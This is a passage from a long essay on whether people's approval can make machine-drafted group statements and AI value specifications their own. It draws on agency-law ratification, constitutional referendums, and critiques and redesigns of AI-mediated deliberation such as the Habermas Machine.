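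Many countries now adopt constitutions in roughly this way: a committee drafts the text, and voters decide whether to approve it. Elkins and Hudson, in *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, count 69 referendums behind the 194 national constitutions in force in 2018. Few people would say these constitutions lack authority because committees wrote them. If a committee may draft a text and leave the decision to voters, it is hard to see why a machine may not do the same.

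### Does the cake example fit a machine?

The girl who chooses is safe because the cutter must eat the piece she leaves. If the cutter divides the cake 70 to 30, the cutter ends up with 30. Suppose instead that the cutter offers the other girl the smaller piece, and neither gets any cake if she refuses. She will probably take it. A vote on a single draft is more like this second arrangement, and so is Harrington's own assembly, which could accept or refuse the senate's proposals but could not swap places with it. The caretaker who offered one party a month had the same advantage as the cutter in the second arrangement.

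Even with two real pieces, a cutter can profit from knowing the chooser's tastes. Suppose cherries cover half of the cake, the chooser cares only about cherries, and the cutter likes every part equally. The cutter can put slightly more than half of the cherry-covered part in one piece and the rest of the cake in the other. The chooser takes the first piece, and the cutter keeps about three quarters of the cake. The chooser has lost nothing by her own standards, since she has more than half of the cherries. A drafter with an accurate reward model is in the cutter's position, and is free to decide any point that voters don't care about enough to change their vote.

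Harrington's second safeguard is missing altogether. A language model will never drive on the roads or pay the taxes that its drafts concern, so it has no stake that would make it divide fairly. Rewarding it for approval encourages drafts that please voters when they vote, but the cutter divides fairly because she has to take the piece that is left. The company behind a model may well have a stake in a draft, for instance if a rule would cost it customers. But if voters reject the draft, the company usually keeps the existing rules, so it isn't left with the worse piece.

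So Harrington's argument offers little support for machine drafting. Rousseau's can still hold when the drafter has no stake, because it relies on the vote rather than the drafter's incentives, but then much depends on the kind of vote.

### Knowing what one approves

Courts have long had to decide when approving someone else's act makes it one's own. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that if an agent makes a deal in the principal's name without permission, the principal can ratify it, which binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. A model that writes "we believe" for a group is doing something similar, since the members never authorised those words and can only adopt them afterwards.

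Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025) cites a ruling that ratification is "essentially a matter of assent", so it doesn't bind a principal who didn't know all of those facts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) similarly requires an agent seeking consent to a conflict of interest to disclose whatever would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. For a group statement, this would cover what the text commits people to, which objections it leaves out, what happens if they reject it, and what goal the machine's designers gave it. Participants usually know what the text commits them to, though the choice-blindness experiments suggest that they may miss a change even to their own views.

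The drafter's interests can be material too. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Engagement Agreement Void Due to Failure to Disclose and Obtain Written Consent* (2026) reports on a law firm that represented more than 300 former patients with similar claims. All of them had signed its engagement agreement, but a California court held the agreement unenforceable because the firm had not told them about a significant potential conflict of interest. A company that asked the public to approve rules for its model without explaining which ones affect its revenue would make a similar mistake.

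An approval must also be of something in particular. DeMott describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that protects clients of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court held that he had not clearly done so, because nothing he signed said that taking the money would ratify the settlement. By this standard, the residents of Bowling Green did not ratify Sensemaker's report by voting on one another's ideas, and OpenAI's participants did not ratify a clause on political persuasion by ranking chatbot answers.

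Silence is an even weaker form of approval. DeMott notes that under German law, the other party to an unauthorised contract can ask the principal whether she ratifies it, and if she doesn't reply within two weeks, her silence counts as refusal. HABERMOLT's weekly email has the opposite default, because what the agent did stands unless the user changes it. Rousseau allows a people's silence to count as consent when they are free to object, but a user who never opened the email has hardly considered whether to object.

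People can adopt a rule by approving it, but even fully informed approval doesn't guarantee that a claim about what they think is true. If a statement reads "most of us would accept slower journeys", checking it requires counting the people who would.

### The weak assent of standard-form contracts

People constantly agree to texts they haven't read and had no chance to change. A customer who clicks "I agree" under forty pages of terms is usually bound by them. Agency law can also bind people who choose not to learn the details. In an Arkansas Supreme Court opinion, Justice Smith wrote that ignorance of the details doesn't protect someone who knows of an unauthorised contract in her name, lets it go ahead and enjoys the benefits. A participant who approves a summary of a thousand opinions, knowing she can't check it, might seem to have accepted the same risk.

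In an influential account, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that such a customer agrees specifically to the few terms she has bargained over, such as the price, and gives blanket assent to the rest of the form as long as it contains nothing unreasonable. Courts can refuse to enforce terms that are unconscionable, meaning too unfair. Proskauer's *California Employment Law Notes* (2026), for instance, reports that a "nearly unreadable" arbitration agreement may be unconscionable.

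Blanket assent works well enough for a phone contract. The customer gets a phone, binds only herself and can eventually switch to another company, while courts and consumer law limit what the small print can contain. A vote on a public rule has few of these protections. Blanket assent is also wrong for a group statement, which is meant to express what its members think, because people can be bound by terms they don't agree with.

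### A real chance to refuse

In *Chong v. Mardirossian Akaragian LLP* (2026), the California Court of Appeal considered how free a ratification has to be. A truck hit Christopher Chong's parked car and left him partly paralysed and brain-damaged. His law firm settled the case for $6,015,000 without his specific permission. He dismissed the firm because little of the money would be left for him after its 45 per cent fee and the insurers' claims. He then accepted the settlement, but later argued that he'd had "no choice" and didn't owe the firm that fee.

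The court disagreed. Chong knew the terms, had a new lawyer and could have repudiated the settlement and gone to trial, although his chance of winning there was only about 20 per cent. His approval would not have counted as truly voluntary if the firm had misled or coerced him, or if he had approved only to limit a loss that the firm itself had caused. (The test decides whether ratification releases the agent from liability. Courts may use a different one for whether it binds the principal to others.)

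On this reasoning, a poor fallback doesn't invalidate an approval unless the person seeking approval is responsible for it. That test is useful when a company wrote both the draft and the rules that will stay in force if the draft fails, but it is too lenient for public decisions. If a man demands a drowning stranger's house in return for a rope, few people would say she owes it to him, even though he did not put her in the water. For an approval to carry moral weight, the fallback must be something people could reasonably be expected to live with, whoever caused it.

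Chile shows that voters can refuse even when they dislike the fallback. In 2020, 78 per cent of them chose to replace a much-amended constitution that dated from the military dictatorship. About 62 per cent rejected an elected convention's draft in September 2022, and about 56 per cent rejected a quite different draft from a second elected body in December 2023, so the old constitution stayed in force. The drafters had good reason to anticipate the voters' wishes and still misjudged them twice, so the power to refuse did not lead to a text that a majority wanted.

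Voters have sometimes objected to who wrote a text as well as to what it said. In 1778 the towns of Massachusetts rejected a constitution written by the state's ordinary legislature, partly because they wanted a specially elected convention to write it. In 1780 they approved one that such a convention had drafted.

Such refusals are unusual. Elkins and Hudson find that voters almost never reject an entirely new constitution, but reject nearly 40 per cent of amendments. This may be partly because a failed amendment leaves the existing text in place, while a country that needs a new constitution may have nothing stable to return to. Politicians also tend to avoid votes they expect to lose.

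A high rate of approval can therefore mean that a draft is good, that its drafters judged public opinion correctly, or that people were afraid to say no. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009) traced how 460 constitutions came into force. A referendum was part of the process in 108 cases, and in 57 of these the only other participant recorded was the executive. Of the 92 constitutions that military regimes adopted, 47 went to a popular vote, and many of those voters approved a text they could not safely reject.

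There is little evidence on whether ratifying a constitution improves what follows. In *The Citizen as Founder* (2008), Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount found "some limited support" for the idea that ratification makes constitutions more legitimate and longer-lasting. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) compared participation in drafting, debate and ratification, and found that participation in drafting had much more effect on the resulting regime. They concluded that a referendum was unlikely to make up for leaving citizens out at the start. Governments that let citizens help with drafting may have been more democratic to begin with, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Still, these findings give no reason to expect a final vote to repair a poor process.

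### Standing and the power to revoke

In agency law, a principal who ratifies a deal binds herself and the other party, who had already agreed to it, but not people who had no part in it. Five people can approve a statement as an account of what they think, but their approval can't set a speed limit for their town. To bind others, they need standing, meaning a right to decide on the others' behalf. Likewise, within a group, a majority's approval binds the members who voted no only if something else makes them subject to majority decisions, as when people buy shares in a company knowing that shareholder votes will settle certain questions.

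It is harder to decide when people may revoke an approval, because an approval that each person could cancel at any moment would bind nobody. California Civil Code § 2314 lets someone undo a ratification only if her consent was defective or she lacked material facts. But that rule suits a completed deal, such as a sale. When an agent keeps acting for someone, the American Law Institute's rule is that the principal can normally end the agent's authority by saying so, even if the two had agreed otherwise.

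Approving a value specification is more like granting continuing authority than making a sale, because the specification will govern cases that nobody considered when they voted. A company may also train a new model that interprets the same words differently. Rousseau argues that a people can say it now wants what some man wants, but can't promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow. Approving a specification as all future models will interpret it comes close to that promise. The remedy is to give the group a right to vote again, but individuals are still bound in the meantime.

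### One statement and 200 residents

Suppose a town of 40,000 selects 200 residents at random to consider its speed limit. They write their opinions, and a machine drafts a statement: "Residential streets should have a limit of 20 miles an hour. Main roads should keep their present limit. Most of us would accept slower journeys in return for safer streets." In a secret ballot, 150 vote for it and 50 against. If the statement had failed, the limit would have stayed at 30 everywhere.

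| Condition | What the vote provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the material facts | Residents can read the rule and know that a machine wrote it, but not which objections it omits | Partly |
| A real option to refuse | The ballot is secret and a "no" costs nothing | Yes |
| A tolerable fallback | The town keeps a limit it has had for years | Yes |
| Standing | The 200 can speak for themselves | Not for the town |
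| Power to revoke | The group disbands after the vote | Only through the council |

The gap in knowledge matters little for the first two sentences, since anyone can see what they require. It matters more if the draft left out a warning from carers that slower journeys would mean fewer home visits, because that warning might have changed some votes. The third sentence is a factual claim, which the organisers could replace with a figure if they asked everyone the question.

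The 150 have adopted the statement in a modest but real sense. They can't fairly complain later that a machine's words were attributed to them, unless it turns out that the organisers hid something important. The other 50 have adopted nothing, so the wording can go no further than "most of us". The rule has no legal force yet, because the residents had no power to make it.

### People who took no part

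The vote is first of all evidence of what the other 39,800 residents would approve. If everyone selected took part, 75 per cent support in a random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a clear majority of the town would probably approve the same statement after the same process. The vote is weaker evidence of how they would vote today, without having read or written anything. The sample can also miss small groups entirely. If 400 people in the town depend on home carers, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of them is in the sample.

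However good this evidence is, the absent residents haven't consented to anything. Rousseau would consider that decisive. He argues in his chapter *Deputies or Representatives* that a law the people have not ratified in person is void, and that the English are free only while they are electing a parliament. He accepts that on this view very few nations have laws. Since his standard rules out nearly every parliament, it can't be a special objection to random samples or to machines.

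Harrington is more accommodating. A whole nation is too large to assemble, so a smaller body may choose for it, provided that its members can never acquire an interest different from everyone else's. Randomly selected residents come fairly close, because they go home afterwards to the same streets. The town's council could go further and pass an ordinance that lets such a panel set the limit. The panel's vote would then bind the absent residents much as a jury's verdict binds people who had no say in choosing the jurors. Its authority would come from the council, which the residents can vote out, and it would be the same if a human clerk had drafted the text. (The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that such arrangements ask everyone else to defer blindly to the panel.)

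Rules for AI models have no such council behind them. The 1,000 Americans who contributed to Anthropic's public constitution could not have bound users in other countries, even if they had voted on its final wording, because nobody with authority over those users had appointed them. A company that promised to follow a sample's decision would bind itself, but its customers would still accept the rules as they accept any other terms of service, by using the product. People whose landlord or employer uses the model to make decisions about them would not have accepted the rules at all.

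## What is missing if people approve but do not draft or argue?

A vote may leave people very little to do, even if it meets every condition for binding them. Some critics regard that as a loss in itself, even when the statement is good and people approve it freely. Palomo Hernández makes the most detailed argument of this kind against the Habermas Machine.

### A division of labour

Palomo Hernández draws on the theorist Matteo Pasquinelli, who argues that automation copies the division of labour, in which somebody splits a process into small tasks to make each one cheaper. The Habermas Machine leaves people two tasks, giving opinions and evaluating statements. Palomo Hernández counts only four points at which they act, always in private, though the last choice, between the first winning statement and the revision, makes a fifth. They never defend an opinion to anyone, and what they write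 becomes material for the model's next draft. Palomo Hernández, borrowing terms from Mark Coeckelbergh, says this makes the participant a "political patient" rather than a "political agent".

The complaints have different causes, and some would be much easier to fix than others.

| What participants lacked | Cause | Could people use the same software without this limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A say in the questions | DeepMind's experiments | Yes, they could choose their own |
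| A link to organised groups or the wider public | DeepMind's experiments | Yes |
| Argument with one another | The procedure, in which everyone writes alone | Yes, they could argue first and write afterwards |
| The option of finding no agreement | The aim of the system | Partly, since a statement can record a disagreement |
| Control of the wording | The software | Only by editing what it writes |

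The Habermas Machine works from a set of written opinions, whether or not the people who wrote them have met. Tessler and colleagues describe private mediation as one feature of the procedure they tested. They also cite a 2023 study of Stanford's online platform, where people talked live and an automated moderator managed the discussion. Participants rated these discussions as highly as ones with human moderators, including on whether the group had considered opposing arguments. So people can use AI in a deliberation and still argue with one another. It is harder for them to keep the drafting, because the Habermas Machine was built to do it.

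### Control of the agenda

Palomo Hernández quotes Dahl as saying that members must have the "exclusive opportunity to decide how and, if they choose, what matters" go on the agenda. People who can only answer questions cannot raise a subject that nobody asks about. The residents who approved a limit of 20 miles an hour might have preferred a bus lane, but the ballot gave them no way to say so.

The wording of a question can also partly determine the answer. One of DeepMind's example questions was whether it would be good to "further" increase taxes on corporations, and Palomo Hernández points out that this can imply that taxes have already risen a lot. Questions that a model writes by imitating old ones focus on subjects that have divided people before, so they will tend to miss an arrangement that everybody accepts only because nobody has challenged it.

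However, Dahl's wording leaves some room for machine-written questions, because he requires that members have an opportunity to control the agenda, whether or not they use it. A club's members still control its agenda when the secretary prepares it, as long as they can add or remove items.

Drafting and arguing don't guarantee control of the agenda either. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) compares citizens' assemblies with AI tools and calls dependence on sponsors and organisers the assemblies' major weakness. Organisers choose the experts, the priorities and the pace. Assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the issues they receive, and tend to approach them "almost as if solving a mathematical problem". Revel and Pénigaud think a tool that accepts free-form opinions might do better, because it could show that people see the problem differently from the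 officials who posed it. That may be too hopeful, since somebody still invites the participants and writes the model's instructions. But the comparison does show that control of the agenda is a separate good, which participants could have even if a machine did the drafting.

### Reasons that get an answer

Another argument, about how people form their views, assumes that many people have no settled opinion on a public question until they have to defend one, and that a reply from someone who disagrees tests their reasons better than writing alone does. If both assumptions are right, a procedure collects opinions too early when it gathers them at the start and then looks for a text to fit them.

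Participants in DeepMind's experiments did sometimes change their minds. Palomo Hernández attributes this to the machine's "imposition of a potential agreement" rather than to argument among equals, but "imposition" is too strong. Tessler and colleagues report that, in surveys after the sessions, participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They also often said they had learned about other viewpoints. People are not always good judges of what has influenced them, but the critique experiment supports the same conclusion. Statements that used participants' objections did better than statements that didn't, so participants' reasons were reaching one another through the draft.

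Participants have only one critique round and can't answer each other's objections. Suppose someone in the voting-age group writes that 16-year-olds should vote because they pay tax, and another participant objects that tourists pay tax too. In conversation, the first person could answer that tourists don't live here, and the two might discover that they both care more about residence than about tax. Instead, the machine receives the objection and may sensibly drop the sentence about tax. The first person then sees a statement that omits her reason, and she never finds out why.

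Revel and Pénigaud offer a partial substitute for debate. They draw on the political theorist Robert Goodin's idea of "deliberation within", which holds that public debate is valuable largely because of how it affects each person's own thinking. A language model could encourage such thinking by prompting people to justify a view, or by showing them facts and testimony that count against it. Revel and Pénigaud add that when members of a long-running assembly come to agree, some may only be conforming. They accept that their proposal supports reflection rather than mutual persuasion, and that even its support for reflection needs a lot of testing.

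Someone who answers a neighbour's objection well may gain an ally, which gives her a reason to look for arguments that the neighbour could accept. People who write alone in response to a model lack that incentive, however thoughtful the prompts are. The model can raise the same objection, and may put it more clearly, but it has no vote, so answering it well doesn't win anyone over.

### Deferring blindly

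In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), Cristina Lafont argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws they obey as reasonable, and can challenge those that they can't. People defer blindly when they accept the decisions of others whose reasoning they can neither check nor influence. Her main target is the proposal to let randomly selected panels make decisions. Panel members hear evidence and change their minds, so by the end they may no longer think like the people they were chosen to resemble. Everyone else would have to obey a decision they did not make and might not agree with.

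This objection is aimed at panels of people who do argue, so it doesn't straightforwardly favour arguing over approving. If 200 residents of a town of 40,000 discuss and write a rule that then takes effect, the other 39,800 have to defer to them. If a machine drafts the rule and all 40,000 vote on it, nobody has to defer to a panel. Tessler and colleagues similarly say that a comparison of face-to-face and digital methods should take into account what people lose when they are left out of the discussion.

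However, the 40,000 voters still defer to the drafter about what other residents said and which arguments to leave out.

Revel and Pénigaud fear a deeper kind of deference. If people came to believe a machine's political judgement was better than their own, they might ask who was qualified to contradict it. They could go on voting without using the vote to disagree. This would also damage their self-respect, which depends partly on seeing themselves as people whose claims count. For now the evidence suggests that people don't defer to AI in this way, since the Germans surveyed in 2025 expected a deliberation to be worse if AI ran it. But people who distrust a system today could come to trust it if it were right for several years, and Revel and Pénigaud's worry would apply most once they did.

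### Learning by taking part

John Stuart Mill valued jury service and local office because they made ordinary people weigh interests other than their own. In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), Carole Pateman argued that people learn to take part by taking part, at work as well as in politics. On this view, a procedure that produces a good text still falls short if it doesn't make citizens more capable.

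*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to new technology. Writing for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, they compare skills such as listening, reasoning and reaching a joint judgement to muscles that weaken without use. They borrow a distinction between two kinds of tool from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool is complementary if people keep the skill when the tool is taken away, as they keep their arithmetic after training with an abacus, and competitive if the skill declines.

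By this test, transcription and translation take almost nothing away from participants. A model's first summary may deprive them of a little practice, but this can be worthwhile if they then question and revise it. Chwalisz and colleagues object to handing over the work of making sense of a discussion. Facilitators told them that when a model summarises a group's transcripts and the organisers present the result as "what you said", it puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. Chwalisz and colleagues also classify as competitive any system that generates consensus from people's views without the people meeting. The Habermas Machine, as DeepMind tested it, fits this description.

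One problem with this argument is that citizens' assemblies reach few people. Chwalisz and colleagues count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. If each had 100 members, they have given practice to about 100,000 people, roughly one in 80,000 of the world's population. Most citizens will never be invited to draft anything. By contrast, nearly 8,000 people joined the consultation in Bowling Green in a single month. They can't have learned much about compromise by pressing "agree" and "disagree", so reaching more people may mean teaching each of them much less.

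There is some evidence that the few who deliberate keep what they learn. Revel and Pénigaud quote a finding by Fishkin's team that a weekend of deliberation can influence how people vote a year later. But a lasting change in someone's vote doesn't show that they gained a lasting skill, and Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested most of these tools for their effect on skills. An experiment based on Krakauer's distinction could have some groups write joint statements with the machine's help every week for two months while others write theirs unaided, and then have every group write one without the machine.

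Even a clear result would not settle who should draft a particular rule, because people can also practise arguing in schools, unions and juries. A town can help its residents become better citizens without having them draft its speed limit. The argument for having people draft becomes much stronger if machines take over the drafting in all of these places at once.

### Answering to one another

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people shut in separate pods, making policy by communicating only with the Habermas Machine. He argues against calling this deliberation. In his view, disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value, so a procedure that avoids friction loses some of the most useful parts of deliberating. He complains that DeepMind measured agreement and endorsement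 but not whether participants came to trust or respect the people they disagreed with.

Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation does little to build trust, empathy or reciprocity, but they think the importance of this depends on the purpose. Two communities in conflict may need trust more than a document, while a committee may mainly need wording that its members can accept.

Privacy does protect people who would otherwise stay quiet. A tenant may not want to criticise a rent policy in front of her landlord, but she can write what she thinks in private, and the group statement need not reveal who said it. Revel and Pénigaud also see less risk that confident or high-status speakers will dominate.

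The protection has a drawback, which Revel and Pénigaud describe in their discussion of ballots. Secrecy shields voters from coercion but removes the accountability that comes with voting in public. Giving opinions in private involves the same trade-off. A resident who wants to keep a homeless shelter off her street can write this down without facing a question from somebody who needs a bed. A mediator might leave her reason out of the statement, but nobody would have asked her to defend it.

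People can gain respect for one another without conversation. In the losers' consent experiment, seeing other participants' experiences raised viewers' respect for them, although nobody could reply. Trust built among people who deliberate together may also not extend to those outside the group. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 randomly selected people for seven weekends in 2019 and 2020. President Macron had offered to put its recommendations to a referendum, but the members declined for most of them. In DemocracyNext's *Politics Without Politicians*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore says that the members did not trust their fellow citizens enough and expected to lose. She says polls showed support for 13 of the 14 main proposals.

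The convention's members did share a sense that the proposals were theirs. Revel and Pénigaud judge assemblies the "clear winner" here. People who have worked together for months become a group with a purpose, claim authorship of their recommendations and take responsibility for them. A machine that combines a thousand private opinions can produce a judgement about the collective, but no group takes responsibility for it. If a minister rejects an assembly's proposal, its 150 members may go to the newspapers, whereas the contributors to a synthesis that a minister ignores may not know who the others were.

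### Would a human drafter be any different?

Nearly all of these losses would also occur if a person wrote the statement. A consultant who collected a thousand private letters and came back with one page for approval would also keep people from arguing with one another, learning to compromise and choosing the words. Palomo Hernández grants that many of the criticisms apply to other deliberations that organisers stage and manage, though the machine may make the faults worse.

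Assemblies rely on outside drafters too. At the French convention, a committee of lawyers turned the citizens' proposals into legal language, and the organisers then disagreed about whether the citizens should vote on the result. Some held that the lawyers were its authors and should remain so, while others wanted the citizens to be able to adopt the text as their own. They compromised by letting the citizens discuss the legal versions with the lawyers online and reject any version that at least 15 citizens opposed. Sixty-eight citizens took part and rejected 5 of the 95 texts. At the final session, the citizens voted on their original proposals and the legal versions together.

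That was ratification of someone else's wording, and it seems to have worked as a check because the members had written the proposals and argued over them for months. They knew what each text was supposed to do and could recognise when a lawyer had changed it. Participants who first meet an idea in a machine's draft lack that knowledge. Helping to write proposals early on can therefore make a later vote more valuable.

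The lawyers were also there to answer questions, and Revel and Pénigaud think a language model can't replace them in that role. They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a company or a state can count as an agent partly because it keeps up a coherent account of itself, so that others know what to expect of it. A model asked why it left out an objection will produce a plausible reason, but it might produce a different one if asked again, and it can't take the blame for the omission.

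Human explanations are less reliable than this contrast implies. The people in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for answers they had never chosen. Revel and Pénigaud anticipate such a reply and say that the difference is partly liability, because a judge or an official can suffer for misapplying a principle, and that the principle is supposed to mean something to her. But an organisation can make one of its staff liable for a machine's draft. Organisers can also test a machine in a way they could not test a human drafter. If the draft on the speed limit omits the carers' warning, they can run the model several times with and without that warning and see whether it ever makes a difference.

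Someone can therefore be accountable for a text she didn't write, but signing it isn't enough. A council officer who publishes a machine's draft under her own name can lose her job over it, but she can't tell the carers why their warning is missing, or whether it should be, unless she has read enough of the opinions to form her own judgement. If there are 15,000 opinions, she probably hasn't read enough of them to do that.

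### Between authorship and approval

Revel and Pénigaud accept machine-written syntheses as a compass that shows a public some possible directions, but they reject any binding use of them. They argue that legitimacy depends on informed consent to the rules for transferring power, and that people can't consent to a process they don't understand. Voting is crude, but people can see how votes are counted in a way that they can't see how a model has weighed one paragraph against another.

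This is a good reason not to let a model's summary settle a question by itself. It is a weaker reason when people vote on the finished draft, because the count is as open as in any other vote and only the drafting remains obscure. Revel and Pénigaud themselves judge a synthesis by whether people can, on reflection, endorse it as their own or reject it, which is close to asking for ratification. They would still treat what people endorsed as a contribution to public debate and leave the decision to institutions that have to answer for it.

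Landemore is more hopeful about deliberation on a large scale. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, Landemore answers the title's question with "a qualified yes", after examining the French Great National Debate of 2019, a low-tech attempt to involve millions of citizens over two months. Since a whole country can't hold one conversation, Landemore would "settle for an approximation", such as many small assemblies with changing members, or online deliberation on a huge scale with the help of AI. Palomo Hernández quotes this phrase and replies that using the Habermas Machine would lower the standard to a minimum, because a process in which people never exchange arguments isn't deliberative.

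The two disagree less once we consider what the machine would replace. A town that used it instead of an assembly would lose the argument, the learning and the shared authorship, but one that used it instead of a four-minute poll would gain written reasons and a chance to object. Landemore's approximation also keeps people talking to one another in small groups, unlike the Habermas Machine as DeepMind tested it.

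In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang call for a citizens' assembly to consider how fast the most powerful AI systems should advance. The assembly would represent the world's population and be independent of AI companies and governments. Landemore and Tang argue that rivals will slow down only if each can trust the others to do the same, which requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. The assembly would have difficulty serving as that witness if a model belonging to one of the rivals had drafted its statement, even if every member had approved the text.

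## Which changes give participants more than a yes or no?

Participants could write the statement themselves and use a model's text only as notes. Several other changes would let them do more than accept or refuse a finished draft. Most of these take extra time, and researchers have tested few of them in real deliberations.

### A small drafting group

Suppose 1,000 residents send in opinions, and twelve of them, chosen by lot, meet for six hours to write the statement. A model sorts the opinions by theme, identifies conflicts and suggests wording. The twelve decide what to keep, and then everyone votes. The meeting takes 72 person-hours, or a little over four minutes per resident. The twelve control the wording, and the other residents can ask them about any objection that is missing.

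People seem to like this division of work. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a civic project in which many participants were happy for AI to tag, group and flag material but wanted people to make the final decisions on analysis and wording. Tessler and colleagues suggest a lighter version, in which a human facilitator edits the Habermas Machine's drafts before the group sees them.

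The lighter version may leave more of the drafting to the machine than it appears to. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit text written by a language model. The researchers trusted the model less when the interface marked unsupported claims and omissions than when it showed ordinary citations, but they didn't edit the text more. They were short of time, and relying on the model spared them some hard thinking. A drafting group that starts with a polished paragraph might rely on it in the same way. It would be safer to give the group the sorted opinions first, and the model's wording only after members have tried their own.

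The twelve now set the agenda for the other 988 residents, so it matters who they are. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked people in the UK which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Sharing a party mattered most. For an assembly on climate change, sharing a level of concern about the climate also mattered more than any demographic trait. The researchers then simulated the selection of panels from 1,151 respondents. Panels balanced by demographics and party reflected the respondents' concern about the climate no better than random ones. An organiser who wants a fair group on speed limits should therefore balance it by views on speed limits. If the twelve are chosen purely at random, there is a 28 per cent chance that none of them holds a particular view shared by a tenth of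 the town.

### Claims that link to their sources

Residents can check a draft more easily if each claim in it links to the comments it came from. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes such a system for the European Union's consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act. Readers can follow any extracted claim back to its source paragraph.

Sensemaker, the tool that wrote Bowling Green's report, can show readers the sources for part of its output. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes links to the original statements and their votes in the passages on common ground and differences of opinion. These passages use only statements with at least 20 votes. The documentation describes no such links for the lists of themes, which the model compiles from the text of the comments without considering votes. The overview at the top of a report draws on those themes and leaves out the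 common ground, so many readers will start with the part that is hardest to check.

Links from a summary to its sources also can't show what the summary omits. A participant has to start from her own comment to find that out. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a system, not yet tested, that would let her ask which clauses her comment influenced and challenge any that misrepresent it. In a hypothetical example, 12 of 200 participants in a debate on transport want disabled people to have better access. The draft mentions only "inclusive design", so one of them objects that it leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The system offers three new wordings, and she picks one. This gives her real power over the text, perhaps too much, because her clause goes into everybody's statement before anyone else has agreed to it.

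Evidence on whether people use such links is mixed. The researchers who took part in the *PaperTrail* study hardly acted on them. People engaged more with the sources and revised the text more richly when they used the interface in *Attribution Gradients* (2025), which lets readers split a sentence into claims and see excerpts for and against each one. *EJAI* (2026) reports on a civic tool about the environmental effects of data centres. Its links to sources helped some participants challenge the AI's claims, but some of them examined the figures on the tool's maps less carefully. One participant noticed something no link would have revealed, that the testimonies probably came only from English speakers, and recommended waiting for other residents' input.

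Checking takes time too. If a statement makes eight claims and each links to three comments of 65 words, reading all the comments takes about six minutes, much longer than reading the statement and voting. Instead of everyone doing this, fifty residents chosen at random could check the links in about five person-hours and report any errors before the vote. But the tenant who criticised her landlord might have reason to worry, since a comment can identify its writer even without a name.

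### Correcting the model's predictions

The Habermas Machine discards most of its drafts based on predicted rankings that participants never see. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants these predictions so that they can correct them during the deliberation. The system could also send a participant a question when its prediction of her views is uncertain.

Participants already rank the shortlist themselves, so correcting the software's predictions of their rankings would matter mainly for the drafts that the simulated election eliminated. Nobody will want to read all 64 drafts, so the software could pick three eliminated ones for each person, choosing drafts for which a different prediction about her might have changed the result. It would show her the ranking it predicted for her, which she could correct in two or three minutes, and then rerun the election.

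Participants would find many errors to correct in a model's predictions of their views. In a test for *Generative Social Choice*, a language model predicted how 100 people had rated statements about abortion on a scale from 0 to 6. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, even though it had each person's long written answers and ratings of other statements.

People may not bother to correct the predictions, however, as the low rate of revision on HABERMOLT suggests. They may also become too confident. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) concerns agents that people help to develop and can ask to edit, and according to its subtitle, participation may drive overtrust. Someone who has corrected three predictions might assume that the rest are right. The plan for that project also included comparing each agent's answers with those its owner gave separately in a survey,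 which is a better check than asking the owner whether the agent seems accurate. Organisers of a deliberation could similarly ask people to rank a few drafts before showing them the predictions.

### Minority reports

When 150 of 200 residents approved the limit of 20 miles an hour, the only trace of the other 50 in the statement was the phrase "most of us". A minority report would let them publish their own text beside it. If five of them spent an hour each writing it and the other 45 spent two minutes each reading and approving it, the report would take 6.5 person-hours.

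A less demanding method is to make the drafter include the objection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that every draft contain at least one minority criticism and a line naming a conflict the group has not resolved. This takes none of the participants' time, but the people whom the draft serves worst would depend on the same drafter to express their objection. That is a serious drawback, given the finding in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* that models represent minority opinions less well. Objectors who write their own report avoid this problem, but none of the experiments described so far tested whether publishing one would make them more willing to accept the result.

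The 50 may also disagree among themselves. Some may want to keep the old limit, while others would prefer speed bumps. Organisers then need a rule for deciding which groups get their own text.

### Several statements, with a guarantee

Generative social choice combines language models with the mathematics of voting to produce a set of statements in which every sufficiently large group of like-minded people is entitled to a statement. In 2025, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* described it as the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation.

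Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. Take n people and a slate of k statements, and match each person with one statement so that every statement has n/k people (rounded up or down if necessary). The slate meets the guarantee if some matching of this kind leaves no group with a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if:

- it has at least n/k members;
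- there is some possible statement that every member would rate at t or higher, for some level t; and
- every member rates her own matched statement below t.

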